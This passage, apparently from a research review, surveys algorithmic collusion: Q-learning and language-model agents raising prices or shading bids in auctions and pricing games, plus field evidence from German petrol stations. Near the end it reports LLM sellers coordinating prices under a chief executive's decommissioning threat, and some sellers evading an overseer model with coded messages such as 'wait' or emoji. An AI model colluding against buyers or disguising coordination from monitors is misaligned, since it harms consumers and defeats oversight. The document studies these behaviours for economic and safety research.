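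*Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, found that information had the opposite effect in auctions for search advertising, where more of it lowered the seller's revenue. Three Q-learning advertisers value a click at 3, 2 and 1 and compete for two positions on the page, which bring five and two clicks. The highest bidder gets the better position, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for each click. The standard competitive benchmark for the seller's revenue is 10. When the advertisers saw and remembered all the bids from the previous round, revenue was 7.2. When each saw only its own profit, revenue was 8.76, or 22% higher.

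The difference comes from the middle advertiser, whose bid sets the price of the top position. It bid 1.2 with full information and about 1.5 without. If it bids above 1.2 when everyone can see the bids, the lowest advertiser raises its bid too, which makes the second position more expensive. The middle advertiser therefore learns to keep its bid down, so the top advertiser pays less.

Decarolis and colleagues then let the advertisers see all the bids but removed their memory. Revenue was close to its level without that information. The same happened when the advertisers kept their memory but gave no weight to future profit. Seeing all the bids therefore lowered revenue only when the advertisers could remember past bids and cared about future profit.

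| Auction | What bidders see after each round | Do they remember it? | Revenue | Competitive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, two equal bidders | Whether they won | No | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| First-price, two equal bidders | Lowest winning bid | No | About 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search advertising | Own profit | No | 8.76 | 10 |
| Search advertising | Own profit and price paid | Price only | 7.79 | 10 |
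| Search advertising | All bids | No | Close to 8.76 | 10 |
| Search advertising | All bids | Yes | 7.20 | 10 |

Bidders can use information about rival bids in two ways. They can correct their estimates, which made first-price bidders compete, or react to each other, which kept bids low in the search auctions. A seller that publishes this information can't choose how the bidders' software will use it. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that their own remedy could backfire if bidders switched to programs with a memory.

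The two studies also differ in payment rule, number of items and whether the bidders are equal, so memory may not account for the whole contrast. But the result for search auctions doesn't seem to depend on Q-learning. A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024), found that revenue also tended to fall with more information when the bidders used neural networks. Revenue also fell when several advertisers bid through the same intermediary, as principals who share a bidding service would.

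### Auctions for contracts

Governments often buy routine goods in auctions where the lowest bidder wins the contract and is paid what it bid. *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, simulated such auctions between two Q-learning firms with no costs. The firms could bid 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. They remembered both bids from the previous round, so the setup is close to the case Banchio and Skrzypacz worried about. After 100,000 auctions, the average bid was 0.6, which is 3.6 times the competitive bid of 1/6. With three firms, the average was 2/6.

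The wide spacing between possible bids exaggerates the first result. If two firms both bid 2/6, each earns 1/6 on average, and undercutting to 1/6 also earns 1/6. Neither gains by undercutting, so 2/6 is a competitive outcome too, and 0.6 is only 1.8 times as high. With three firms, 2/6 isn't a competitive outcome, because each firm would earn only 1/9 by sharing the contract but 1/6 by undercutting.

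In the run Tai examined closely, the firms settled on bids of about 2/3. If the second firm undercut by bidding 1/2, the first would bid 1/6 in the next auction. Tai calls this only suggestive evidence of punishment.

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, conclude that lowest-bid auctions generally resist tacit coordination. In their model, each firm chooses between a fair price and one 30% higher, and the higher price earns nothing unless every firm charges it. They tested five learning algorithms, including some based on neural networks. With two equal firms, four ended with both firms charging the higher price in 3–16% of runs. The fifth, upper confidence bound (UCB), did so in 58% of runs. UCB chooses whichever action has the highest plausible payoff given the results so far.

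UCB's result may have little to do with strategy. The algorithm doesn't choose at random, so two copies that receive the same payoffs will make the same choices. The two firms chose different prices in only 2% of runs, which suggests that they moved in step and rarely found out what undercutting would earn. UCB's rate of collusion was still 43% with five equal firms but fell to 8% when the five differed in strength.

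The resistance of the other algorithms is also weak evidence, because each run lasted only 100 auctions, compared with 100,000 in Tai's study. The most collusive of the four chose the fair price together in 37% of runs, the higher price together in 16% and different prices in 47%. Two firms that each independently picked the higher price 40% of the time would produce almost the same figures, so these firms may not have learned much yet. With only two prices to choose from, they also couldn't outbid each other by a small step, which is how Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders returned to low bids.

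Market conditions can affect collusion as much as the algorithm does. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) simulated power markets and found that learning bidders sustained supracompetitive outcomes, particularly when network bottlenecks limited where electricity could flow.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field study concerns posted prices rather than auctions. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, so researchers have detailed records and each station's software can track competitors' prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the study in an article with the same main title.

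Nobody outside the companies knew which stations used the software, so the team inferred it from sudden changes in four aspects of pricing behavior, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software arrived.

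Stations that adopt pricing algorithms may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that head offices help pay for new technology. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate would be wrong if head offices changed something else about pricing at the same time.

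The effect on margins was much stronger where stations faced competition, though software that only predicted demand better should also help a station with no local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them adopted the software than when none did. In a 2020 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues report that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted it. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

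This evidence is consistent with the software having softened competition, but it doesn't show that independent programs learned to collude on their own. The team couldn't see which software each station used, and if neighbouring stations bought the same product, its supplier might have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

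Evidence from online shops has similar limits. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Musolff documented repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, and Brown and MacKay showed that when some sellers can change their prices faster than others, that difference is enough to raise prices for all of them.

### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues, like many economists, reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. They would expect high prices without these only if somebody had failed to maximise profit. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders don't collude by this definition, since they keep no record of their rivals' actions and so can't deliberately punish them.

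*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise even when neither seller makes threats and both pursue their own profit sensibly. One seller first commits to a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns at least as much per round as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The other seller then chooses its pricing with that algorithm in place.

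For example, suppose a learning algorithm competes with a second seller, costs are zero, customers will pay at most 1, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. The second seller draws its price at random every round, so that the price is at least p with probability 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. If the algorithm charges p, or just below it, it wins with probability 0.37/p and earns 0.37 on average. Every price in the range earns the same, so the algorithm has no reason to undercut. A slight adjustment to the odds makes it prefer a price near 1. The second seller then wins most rounds at its lower random prices and also earns about 0.37 on average, while customers pay about 0.74 on average instead of a price near zero.

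The second seller's prices don't depend on anything the learner does, so they can't contain a threat. The second seller also has a reason not to charge just under 1 in every round, because the learner would soon undercut it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices are high whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The learner shares in the gains, so its owner has no strong reason to replace it. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, they prove that the two sellers' methods can form an equilibrium, in which neither seller would gain by switching. They can guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in their numerical results prices reach at least 74% of it.

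The results cover two sellers and a fixed total demand, and they depend on the second seller adapting to the first one's algorithm. When both sellers use common no-regret algorithms in the market where the lower-priced seller makes every sale, prices fall to the competitive level. But *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that a no-regret guarantee by itself doesn't rule out collusion in the kind of market Calvano and colleagues studied, which complicates proposals to audit algorithms by measuring their regret.

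Users can also bring about collusive outcomes by misreporting their values to the no-regret programs that bid for them in auctions, according to work by Kolumbus and Nisan that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite.

### Is Q-learning too slow and too easy to exploit?

Critics object that no firm would wait for Q-learning programs to finish learning. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds. At one price change every five minutes, that would take about eight years, during which the firm would set many of its prices at random.

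If an auction ran every second, the same number of rounds would take ten days. Calvano and colleagues also found that profits began to rise long before learning was complete. Part of the delay comes from Q-learning, which updates one estimate at a time. Algorithms that adjust neighbouring estimates together could learn faster.

Firms could also train their programs in simulations before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The gain then recovered to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Simulated training would therefore help programs learn to collude much faster, but a program probably couldn't collude with an unfamiliar one immediately.

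*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) accepts that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, but argues that a firm could write the finished strategy directly. Its programs learned to charge the monopoly price if both firms charged either the monopoly price or the competitive price last round, and the competitive price otherwise. Writing this rule directly avoids the slow learning, but a firm that does so has chosen to collude, so the software no longer develops the collusion by itself.

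Language-model agents need far fewer rounds to start colluding. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of them reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average.

The other half of the objection is that a cleverer rival could exploit such a simple program. Calvano and colleagues calculated how much more each trained program could have earned with the best possible response to its partner. The average was 0.2% in the setting they studied most closely, and it never exceeded 1.2% in any setting. A smarter opponent would therefore gain almost nothing from trying to exploit a trained program, and would do best to go along with the high prices. Calvano and colleagues leave open whether a rival could exploit the programs while they are still learning. A theorem by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues partly answers this for no-regret learners by showing that a rival that adapts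 to the learner for its own benefit also raises the learner's profit.

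## What language models do when they cannot exchange messages

A language model can set prices or bid with only a few sentences of instruction. In several experiments, pairs of models have settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages.

### Two sellers and two sets of instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the two-firm pricing game that Calvano and colleagues had used to study Q-learning. Each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was a machine. Each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 previous rounds. It also saw two notes it had written to itself the round before, one on its plans and one on its insights.

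The researchers chose GPT-4 because, when it set prices as a monopolist, it came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three test runs. Four other models from the same period never did, and Claude 2.1 refused to set prices in two of its three runs.

Fish and colleagues compared two instruction texts, called here the profit text and the undercutting text. Both told the agent to make the user's long-run profit its top priority and encouraged it to explore, and neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. The profit text added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting text allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

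Both texts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs of 300 rounds each. With the undercutting text, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69. The profit gain, as Calvano and colleagues measure it, was about 55%. Prices were higher with the profit text, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the undercutting text doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the profit text answered yes all 20 times Fish and colleagues asked them whether undercutting usually sells more.

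When an agent with the profit text faced one with the undercutting text, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the undercutting text charged less than its rival and earned more.

Fish and colleagues also rewrote the undercutting text to tell agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, less patient firms should find collusion harder, but the average price barely changed, falling from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all made the agents think about it more.

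In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and the profit text. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79, the median price was 1.72, and the average profit gain was about 43%. Prices were lower than with GPT-4 and the same text, but still above the competitive level.

### Planting a worry about price wars

Agents with the profit text wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round and replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. They erased the agent's insights, let it choose a price, and compared that price with the one it had originally set.

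Across 3,024 such comparisons, the planted sentences raised prices by an average of 0.039. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the undercutting text and 0.020 for agents with the profit text, which may already have been avoiding price wars without writing about it. Planting sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the insights, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

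The effect is small, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. The test shows that worry about a price war can raise a price, but not that it explains most of the gap or that the rival would have started a price war if the agent had cut its price.

### Low bids in a first-price auction

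Fish and colleagues then tested GPT-4 in the auction where Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning programs had learned to bid low. The item was worth 1, 3.2 or 10 to both bidders, depending on the run. Competition should push both bids up to that value, or to within a cent of it, because the agents effectively bid in whole cents.

After each auction, losing bidders learned the winning bid, and the winner learned the lowest bid that would still have won. The agents could look back over 100 rounds of this feedback, along with their own bids, payments and profits. They also kept notes, as in the pricing game.

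The two instruction texts for the auction differed by a single clause. In one, the clause was a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agent wins. In the other, it was a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. Each text was used in four 300-round runs at each of the three values, for a total of 24 runs across both texts.

Agents given the reminder about winning offered about their full value and made an average profit of 0.6% of that value. Agents given the reminder about payments often bid well below their value and made an average profit of 11.5%. Two bidders with the payment reminder together kept 23% of the item's value, leaving the seller about 77%.

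| Bidders | Feedback | Seller's revenue, as a share of the item's value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Whether they won | 24% |
| Q-learning | Lowest winning bid | About 90% |
| GPT-4, reminder about payments | Lowest winning bid | About 77% |
| GPT-4, reminder about winning | Lowest winning bid | About 99% |

Disclosing the lowest winning bid had made the Q-learning programs much more competitive, but GPT-4 with the payment reminder often bid low despite having the same information. If its bids were around 0.77, that information showed that a slightly higher bid would win every auction instead of half of them. Banchio and Skrzypacz had warned that disclosure, their proposed remedy, might fail with bidders that remember past rounds, and GPT-4 remembered 100 rounds.

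The comparison has limits. Fish and colleagues didn't run a version without the feedback, so that feedback may still have raised GPT-4's bids. The Q-learning results also come after a million auctions, while the GPT-4 runs lasted 300. A bidder that shades its bid after reading a reminder about lower payments may just be following the hint. The seller loses either way, and a principal who wants to save money could easily write such a reminder.

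### Adding bidders

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety) studies repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform posts a payout for a job and language-model agents decide when to accept it. A Dutch auction for a job runs upward, with the payout starting low and rising until an agent accepts. The payout is higher if all the agents wait, but an agent that accepts just before the others gets the job.

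Tolety derives a closed-form threshold for when waiting can be an equilibrium. The trade-off resembles the one behind the 1 − 1/n threshold for rings in repeated first-price auctions. In simulations with several language models, the agents couldn't communicate but coordinated through various mechanisms. Payouts were above competitive levels when there were few bidders and returned to competitive levels as more joined.

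That pattern fits Tolety's model, but it would also appear if the agents weren't reasoning about future rounds. Suppose each agent independently has an 80% chance of waiting, out of habit. Two agents would both wait 64% of the time, but ten would all wait only about 11% of the time. Since one early acceptance ends a Dutch auction, adding bidders restores competition even if nothing deters the agents.

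*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports the same trend in a pricing game between copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose instructions included a discount factor of 0.95. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle on similar prices, three took 208 and four took 542. Five never settled within 1,000 rounds. The paper reports final prices 11% above the competitive price for four sellers and 3% above it for five, but it compares both with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. As sellers join, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises, so the table uses separate benchmarks for each number of sellers, calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

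| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance covered from competitive to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

On this measure, the price reached the monopoly level exactly with three sellers, and ended 23% above the competitive price with four and 15% above it with five. The figure for five sellers is based on the lowest price any of them charged in the last round, so the average was probably higher. Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped buyers, but prices didn't return to the competitive level.

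### Dividing two markets

Agents can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets, as some bidding rings do. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two goods, A and B. In the main setting, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total output of that good.

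If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the good it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good, each has a monopoly, produces 60 units and earns 1,800. A firm could then make 20 units of the other good and earn an extra 200 that round, which would reduce its rival's profit.

Lin and colleagues ran six models for 50 rounds, always pairing a model with a copy of itself. Many of the pairs divided the markets. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one good. Consumer surplus, which is what buyers gain from paying less than the goods are worth to them, was 73% of its competitive level. A perfect cartel would have reduced it to 67%.

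GPT-4.1 divided the markets even when the costs were 49 and 50, so a firm probably doesn't give up its more expensive good mainly because it earns less there.

Firms never re-entered a market they had left, even though re-entry would have been profitable in the short run. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation. Another possible explanation is that the agents kept to a plan that was working. Lin and colleagues describe no test in which one firm was forced to re-enter, which would have shown whether the other retaliated.

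### Does it matter if the models differ?

Most of these experiments pair a model with itself. Two copies can end up at the same price because they reason alike, but competitors may well buy their agents from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests different models together in a four-firm version of the pricing game, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others do not earns 0.34.

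The experiment covered eleven markets: four with a single model, six with two firms from each of two models, and one with all four models. Each market had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives results from the last 50 rounds. The "expected" column shows the average of the profit gains the same models reached in their single-model markets. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the 50 rounds.

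| Models in the market | Profit gain | Expected | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 72% | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 79% | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 | 16 |
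| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixing models had no consistent effect. Markets that paired Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more collusive than expected, while the market with all four models was close to competitive. Across all the mixed markets combined, the profit gain did not differ significantly from that in the single-model markets. Among the individual mixes, only the drop in the four-model market stayed significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and only on one of two tests.

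Opening prices explain much of the pattern. In every run, Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude at exactly 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds until Gemini and Claude nearly stopped changing theirs. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher. GPT kept making small adjustments, and two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep almost any market from settling.

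In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the model that kept prices higher gained less. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference led to a profit gain of 87% for the DeepSeek firms and 59% for the Gemini firms. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek always earned more than the model it was paired with, and GPT always earned less.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* varies other things that firms might do differently, with two sellers and ten runs for each combination:

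| Pair | Average price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 195 |
| One patient agent, one that values only the current round | 1.62 | 141 |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices, one that doesn't | 1.58 | 151 |
| A language model and a trained Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | Never |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | Never |
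| A 32-billion- and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 458 |

Differences in patience and information lowered prices but left them above the competitive level of 1.47. A difference in model size slowed the pair down without lowering the price much. In the run examined most closely, the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one learned to follow it. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, the program kept changing its price in ways the model couldn't control, and prices stayed closer to the competitive level.

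Other evidence also suggests that buyers can't count on competition just because sellers use models from different providers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, based on Lin and colleagues' two-good market, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In double auctions, *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found that mixed groups of sellers weren't always less prone to collude than groups running a single model.

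### Is anyone enforcing the high price?

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if something deters firms from undercutting. Fish and colleagues looked for such a deterrent in their price records and found that an agent's price tended to rise and fall with its rival's price from the previous round, by 0.10 per unit with the profit text and 0.02 with the undercutting text. They read this as consistent with reward and punishment.

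Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show why that pattern is weak evidence. In this game, a firm that cares only about current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, by about 0.3 to 0.4 for each unit the rival cuts. They ran Fish and colleagues' procedure with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it to consider only the current round. That instruction gave it no reason to punish its rival, yet its price still moved by 0.21 for each unit change in the rival's price.

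Tran and Yu test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers as far as the software allows, so any difference comes from the cut. If both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 in the next round scores 1. A firm that maximises only current profit would score about 0.37.

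GPT-5.2 scored 1.01 under Fish and colleagues' procedure, so it responded to price cuts much more strongly than a short-sighted firm would. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Of the other six, one settled above the monopoly price, two settled at low prices, two had prices still falling after 100 rounds, and one ended with the two firms' prices far apart. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant. Punishment and high prices evidently don't always occur together, since GPT-5.2 was the only model that punished price cuts among the nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game with instructions but no extra training.

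#### Caution

An agent may keep its price high because it tends not to change its price, even if its rival would never retaliate. Gemini and Claude behaved this way in the four-firm experiment. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, they cut their own price in the next round only 22% and 18% of the time, respectively. Responding so rarely can't deter much undercutting, and DeepSeek profited from undercutting Gemini for the rest of the run. The high price lasted because most firms had stopped trying new prices.

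Caution also distorts prices in markets where collusion is unlikely. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction where the competitive price was $2.00 and six trades per round would realise all possible gains. After five rounds, the average price was $2.24 among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents and $1.82 among GPT-5.4 agents, compared with $2.03 in the original experiment with people. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by a cent at a time instead of closing a deal, and they averaged only 3.5 trades in the last round.

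Hard bargaining and slow learning are more likely explanations for those prices than collusion, because there were so many traders on each side and only five rounds. But an investigator who saw only the prices might suspect the Gemini sellers and the GPT-5.4 buyers of colluding. A 12% gap from the competitive price is similar in size to some of the effects in the pricing experiments.

#### Poor exploration

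Some agents end up with high prices because they never find more profitable ones. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half of what it would have under competition, yet the agents described a stable, cooperative arrangement in their notes. GPT-only markets drifted to an average of 2.62, well above what a cartel would choose. The firms gained nothing from the higher price, and their agents' notes contained no profit calculations.

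*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found something similar with GPT-5 mini. Two patient copies charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price of 1.47. By the experiment's demand formula, charging 2.31 earns each firm only about 7% more than competition would, while the monopoly price earns 51% more. Two copies that valued only the current round charged 1.05, barely above cost. The first price is too high and the second too low for a careful profit-maximiser.

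The units of money can also affect how collusive a model's prices look. If every amount of money in the game is ten times larger, a firm should charge ten times as much. Tran and Yu tested this change on seven open models or settings, and the apparent level of collusion changed in six. Qwen3-8B had priced above the competitive level by nearly twice the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but after the change it charged almost exactly the monopoly price. In a simulated asset market, the same model hardly adjusted its orders to the volume of other trading. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, it scored −5.1 in a thin market and 1.4 in a busy one, and it ignored its rival in both.

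Poor exploration explains some of these results, but the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's higher price has more to do with the instruction to value the future. Alone in the market, the model tried prices as high as $5 and found one within 1% of the most profitable. Two copies told to value only the current round settled at the competitive price of $1.47 without knowing the demand formula, while two copies told to value future rounds settled at $1.80.

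#### Imitation of training text

Language models have been trained on textbooks about competition, and probably on papers about this pricing game. A patient agent could avoid price cuts because of the warnings against price wars in texts about patient firms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, one agent had written notes by round 16 that linked its discount factor of 0.95 with avoiding "a ruinous price war", though it did not yet have much experience of its rival.

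Instructions can push agents away from collusion just as strongly. When GPT-5 mini agents were told to avoid collusion, two patient copies charged 1.04, less than firms competing for profit would charge. They seem to have acted out the opposite of collusion instead of working out the best independent price. The wording effects that Fish and colleagues found in the pricing game and the auction are also easier to explain as agents acting out their instructions than as agents calculating future profits.

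None of these experiments separates imitation from reasoning. Lin and colleagues chose a two-good market partly because little has been written about it. Their agents still divided the market, but they could have been applying advice about simpler ones. The distinction also matters less than it might seem, because an agent that copied the rule "match any price cut" from a book can deter undercutting as well as one that worked it out. Fish and colleagues suggest that each new antitrust case may add to the public text from which later models learn to price this way.

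#### The same profits with and without enforcement

Training can produce agents that look identical until a rival undercuts them. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for profitable choices. Some copies trained against a rival that always repeated their last price, and they learned that cutting prices was unprofitable. Others trained against a rival that kept undercutting them, and they learned to match its cuts.

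Tran and Yu then paired agents with copies of themselves. Some agents had learned not to cut prices, and others had learned to match a rival's cuts. In the main examples of both kinds, the pair charged about twice its costs and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. When Tran and Yu forced a 10% price cut, the agents that had learned not to cut didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. The agents that had learned to match cuts matched it in full, and the cut lost money. But only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

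Fish and colleagues do not report forcing a bidder to deviate from its usual bid in their first-price auctions. If one GPT-4 bidder with the payment reminder had suddenly raised its bid, its rival might have retaliated, matched the higher bid and stayed there, or kept bidding low. The low revenue is compatible with all three responses, and only retaliation would show that the bidders were punishing competition.

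## What language models do when they can talk to each other

The agents in the previous experiments had to guess their rivals' intentions from prices and sales. With a message channel, an agent can propose a price, suggest whose turn it is to win, or threaten a rival that undercuts it. But these agreements aren't binding, so an agent can also agree to a price and then undercut it. Language models have done all of these things, although their agreements haven't always increased their profits.

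### Five sellers with a shared channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had five buyers and five sellers trade lots of an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to every buyer and $80 to every seller. Each agent could post one bid or ask per round and trade at most one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices. In the basic version, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions told sellers to maximise their company's profit but did not suggest how to use the messages.

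Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, halfway between the two values, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand, so a price of $93 doesn't by itself show that competition failed. Comparing versions of the experiment is more informative. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. Its last column is a rough estimate, found by dividing total profit by the average profit per lot.

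| Sellers | Average trade price | Total profit of all sellers | Trades (of 150 possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) | 43 |
| The same, with an overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) | 58 |
| The same, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) | 23 |
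| The same, with both | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) | 28 |
| *Messages, with both GPT-4.1 and Claude buyers:* | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | $91.44 (89.57–93.22) | $603 (474–746) | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 (87.82–90.97) | $638 (452–812) | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 (86.33–90.97) | $536 (463–613) | 62 |

Messages changed how the sellers behaved. They asked for more than $90 on average, and their asks moved closer together over the session. One seller used its first message to urge the others to hold firm and not undercut each other too quickly. A smaller model that scored the sellers' private reasoning also detected more signs of coordination when the sellers could send messages.

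The effect on actual trades is much less certain. With messages, the average price was $2.81 higher, but the two intervals overlap, and the resulting $90.52 is hardly above the supposed competitive price. Sellers who could exchange messages earned 26% less in total than those who could not. The profit intervals also overlap, so the loss may be partly chance, but there is no sign that messaging increased sellers' profits.

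Sellers who could message each other seem to have lost sales by asking too much. By the rough estimate above, sellers made about 43 trades with messages and 79 without. If all 150 lots had sold at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500, more than twice what any group earned. In most pricing experiments, a formula simulates the customers, and some of them always buy at a higher price. Here the buyers were also language models, and they could refuse to trade.

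The comparison between models is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers and traded at higher prices, while the mixed group earned the most, but all three price intervals overlap. The GPT-4.1 sellers earned $451 in the basic version and $603 with both GPT-4.1 and Claude buyers. That difference is almost as large as the apparent effect of messages, even though the sellers and their channel were the same.

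### A demanding boss and an overseer

Agrawal and colleagues then added a message from the company's chief executive to the sellers' instructions. The message said management was tracking the average price of each seller's closed trades and would decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. Trade prices rose to $96.26, well outside the interval for the basic version, and sellers coordinated from the start. In round 10 of one session, a seller praised the group's unity for protecting margins and noted that nobody had sold anything.

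The target was badly chosen, because a seller judged on the average price of its closed trades does better by refusing a sale at $88 than by accepting it, even if no other seller joins in. Some of the price increase may therefore be unrelated to collusion, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Total profit was $378, no higher than without the pressure.

In another version, an overseer model read the sellers' messages every round and scored them from 1 to 4 for collusion. The instructions warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if the exchange caught them colluding. The first score of 4 triggered a permanent limit of five characters per message for all sellers. Prices fell to $86.24, and the interval around that figure doesn't overlap with the one for the basic version.

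Some sellers kept trying to coordinate by sending "wait", a downward arrow or an emoji. One planned a message that would gauge the others' mood without looking like price fixing. Others followed the limit and sent neutral messages.

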